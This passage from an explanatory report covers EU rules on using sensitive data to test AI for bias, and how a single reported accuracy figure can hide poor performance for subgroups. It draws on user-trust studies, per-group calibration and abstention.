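- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
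- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for limits of this kind in a joint opinion in January 2026. They recommended that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

Article 4a lets more organizations use sensitive data to look for bias, but expressly doesn't require them to look. For example, the article allows the provider of a chatbot that isn't high-risk to test whether the chatbot serves ethnic groups equally, but leaves that choice to the provider. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but the European Parliament and Council postponed that duty to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. These providers may already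 use sensitive data to prepare.

Some of the conditions make testing harder. Khani and Ribeiro showed that a repaired gap can return when developers fix something else, but by then the developers may have had to delete the data that would reveal it. The ban on access by others makes it hard for companies to pool records on a group that is too small for any one of them to study alone. But the condition about synthetic data is easier to meet than it looks, because Han's experiment with Korean dialects is good evidence that generated text can make a model seem better at a dialect than it is.

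Developers can avoid part of the conflict by testing the model instead of tracking its users. Lin and colleagues used rewritten questions to find a gap without recording any user's ethnicity. But such a test can't measure how often users encounter the errors or which users give up on the product.

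## What a reported accuracy lets a user trust

Most people who use a language model never see its accuracy for each subgroup. At best they know a single overall figure, such as "95% accurate", and have to use it to decide whether to rely on an answer.

### From the average to one person's questions

If a model scores 95% on a random sample of questions from some population, it has about a 95% chance of correctly answering another random question from that population. That figure applies to a particular user only if they ask a similar mix of questions. Otherwise, the accuracy they can expect is the average of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by each subgroup's share of their questions instead of its share of the test.

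The hypothetical model from the start of this report scored 60% on a weak subgroup and 96% on everything else. Its average was 95.3% because the subgroup made up only 2% of the test. A user with 80% of their questions in that subgroup should expect an accuracy of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 96%, or 67.2%. Over 50 questions, that means about 16 wrong answers, compared with the two or three they would expect from the average.

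A user who knows only the average can't do this calculation, but can work out the lowest accuracy a subgroup could have. At worst, all the errors fall in one subgroup, so a subgroup's error rate is at most the overall error rate divided by the subgroup's share of the test. With 95% accuracy overall, a subgroup that makes up half the test has an accuracy of at least 90%, and one that makes up a tenth has at least 50%. If a subgroup makes up 5% or less, its accuracy could be zero.

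Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes another way an average can mislead. This theoretical model compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions the system can answer, and the spans are questions where it has to guess from the nearest pylons, with more risk on longer spans. If spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate, the average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the 8-meter spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance.

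This discrepancy arises only if the test counts every span equally. A test that samples questions in proportion to how often users ask them would give 6.8 meters directly, but that would still be an average over all users.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people respond to a reported accuracy. They asked 1,994 crowdworkers to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. After each prediction, the workers saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in an earlier test, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

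Workers who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally followed it more often than those who read a lower figure or none. Halfway through, all the workers learned that the model had gotten 80% of the first 20 dates right. The stated accuracy still had an effect after that, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's answer, down from 6.1%. In a second experiment, the difference between workers told 60% and those told 90% was no longer significant once they had seen the model get only 55% right.

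People therefore adjust a published figure based on experience. But these workers learned only the model's total score, not which predictions were wrong, so they could not tell whether the model did badly on a particular kind of couple.

Reporting any accuracy figure may also make a system seem more trustworthy. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to detect deception with a machine's help. Participants trusted the machine more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy, although random guessing is also 50% accurate on a yes-or-no question.

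In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

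A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth up to 45 cents per use here, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25. The value falls by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. Participants may have doubted their own instructions to the tool or disliked the risk, so the low bids after one failure aren't necessarily a mistake, but they still reacted weakly to a large difference in reliability. Whether the failures were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams also made no significant difference to the average bid.

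### Learning where a system fails

Users do better when they can recognize a pattern in a model's errors. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which an AI system judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by overruling the system. Accepting therefore made money on average only if the system was right more than 80% of the time.

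When the system failed only on objects that fit a simple description, such as small circles, players gradually learned to overrule it on those objects. They still improved when the system got some of those objects right, though learning was harder. But when the system failed on 85% of the objects that fit the description and 15% of the others, players barely improved, and only about half chose correctly. More complicated descriptions also lowered their earnings. Bansal and colleagues dropped the worst-performing quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

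With these payoffs, someone who accepted all of the invented model's answers would earn about 3.1 cents per question on the original test. The user with 80% of their questions in the weak subgroup would lose 2.6 cents per question. If that user overruled the model in the subgroup, they would gain 0.6 cents per question. But the model also makes errors outside the subgroup and is often right inside it, and players found this kind of pattern hardest to learn.

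Teaching people the pattern may be quicker. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people which exam questions they would use GPT-3.5 for, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of them got better at anticipating its failures. Their accuracy in doing so rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit. They saw the same questions both times, and the study had no untaught comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain.

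An earlier study that Stringham and colleagues build on found no benefit from such teaching, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Someone who knows the model is unreliable on a question may still not know the answer.

As models improve, there may be fewer failure patterns to teach users. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school math problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time, leaving out one type with 0% accuracy. They found five for GPT-3.5, which covered 38% of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, which covered 11%. A user who learned to recognize that one type would still have no warning of most of GPT-4o's errors.

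### Relying too much and giving up too soon

Users can trust a model too much or too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The opposite mistake is to abandon a useful system. Someone whose first three questions to the invented model fall in its weak subgroup may give up on it, even though it would have answered 96% of their other questions correctly.

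In experiments reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), people who gave feedback on tasks with objectively correct answers trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even if it had improved in response. Giving feedback on matters of opinion had no such effect. A developer who asks a badly served group to report errors may therefore lose some of that group's trust while fixing the problem.

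### Whether badly served groups trust less

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented varieties of US English about speech recognition. Most felt that the technology ignored their cultural background and said they constantly had to adjust to make it work. They still had high expectations of it and were willing to help improve it. All respondents used voice technology regularly, so the survey missed people who had given up on it. It also had no comparison group, so the results can't show whether these speakers trust the technology less than others do.

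*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that mistrust in such communities is a rational response to risk rather than a defect in users' attitudes. That is plausible, but people can still depend on a system they distrust.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind of dependence among 452 visitors to a museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors read Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty, and chose which of two pictures each message described. Those who knew no Spanish failed to notice any type of error, even awkward English that other English speakers had spotted in an earlier check. Many relied on the translations because they had no way to judge them, not because they thought them correct. Visitors learned after each choice whether it was right, and those misled by a bad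 translation became more cautious about using machine translation again. People often don't get that feedback in everyday life.

Users who notice that a system doesn't fit their language may be no more likely to check its answers. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who complained about wrong, misleading or unsourced answers, 91.5% said they checked answers elsewhere, compared with 80.8% of the others. For complaints about language or culture, the figures were 86.0% and 82.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The respondents were mostly young, well educated and recruited online, and they reported their own habits, so the survey is weak evidence about less experienced users.

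The wording of an answer also matters. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o answer exam questions and express how sure it was. Separately, they showed bilingual people hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the AI or look up the answer. The table covers only answers that expressed near certainty.

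| Language | Confident answers that were wrong | Confident answers people relied on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The product roughly estimates how often someone would rely on a confident answer that is wrong. It is only rough because it combines two different sets of questions and assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. GPT-4o also expressed doubt more often in Japanese than in English, which should have protected users, but the bilingual participants relied on answers that expressed doubt more in Japanese than in English too.

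In these tests, worse service did not reliably make people more careful. None of the studies compared a group's trust with the error rate that group experiences, so they can't show whether the trust is justified. The studies also leave out most of the languages that models handle worst. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models did well on questions about US culture but much worse on questions in Amharic about Ethiopian culture.

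### Results for each subgroup

Developers usually publish test results in documents called model cards or system cards. If these listed accuracy by subgroup, users could estimate how accurate a model would be on their own mix of questions. In tests by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 81% in English and 78% in German on the same exam questions, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 59% in English and 23% in German, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Machine translation of the German questions may explain part of the drop. Even so, choosing the small model for German customers because of its English score would be a serious mistake.

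A published list of accuracies by group can't cover subgroups that nobody has identified. Their results are counted within the groups that are listed. Suppose a model card reports 92% accuracy in Spanish, and 5% of the Spanish questions come from speakers of one regional dialect. The model could get all of those questions wrong and still score 92%. Splitting Spanish by region would reveal this failure, but not one that affects only legal questions from that region. If the test contains no questions from a subgroup, no breakdown of the results can show how the model performs on it.

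A list of a model's known weaknesses may even mislead people whose groups it leaves out. Someone whose dialect isn't listed may conclude that the model handles it well, when nobody has tested it.

### Confidence and abstention

Each answer can come with its own confidence score, so people in subgroups that nobody has named could in principle use it to spot unreliable answers. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that, for example, 90% of answers with 90% confidence are right. But overall calibration, like average accuracy, can hide a weak subgroup. Of 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, 950 might come from the majority, with 870 correct, and 50 from a subgroup, with 30 correct. In total, 900 are correct, which matches the 90% confidence, but only 60% of the subgroup's answers are correct.

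To be useful to everyone, the score has to satisfy a stricter condition for every group g and every confidence level c:

P(correct | confidence = c, group = g) = c

GPT-4o's wording failed a simple version of this test. The model's most confidently worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Developers can run the test only on groups they have identified, so a score that passes for every identified language may still fail for a dialect they haven't identified.

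If a model's confidence scores are accurate, it can abstain, or decline to answer, when its confidence is too low. With the payoffs in Bansal and colleagues' game, it should abstain when its confidence is below 80%. Gans shows that abstaining can make a system worth using even when it would not be worth relying on all its answers.

When a model abstains, the user avoids a possible wrong answer but still has no answer. If the invented model declined every question in its weak subgroup, its accuracy on the questions it did answer would rise from 95.3% to 96%, and it would still answer 98% of the test. But the user with 80% of their questions in that subgroup would get answers only to the other 20%. Developers who use abstention therefore need to report, for each subgroup, how many questions the model answers and how many of those answers are correct.

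For someone in a subgroup that no document mentions, the best evidence may be a small test of their own. They can ask 20 typical questions whose answers they already know, in their usual wording. If the model gets 14 right, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 85%. That is too wide for a precise estimate of the model's accuracy, but it is entirely below 95%, so a reported accuracy of 95% doesn't apply to their questions.
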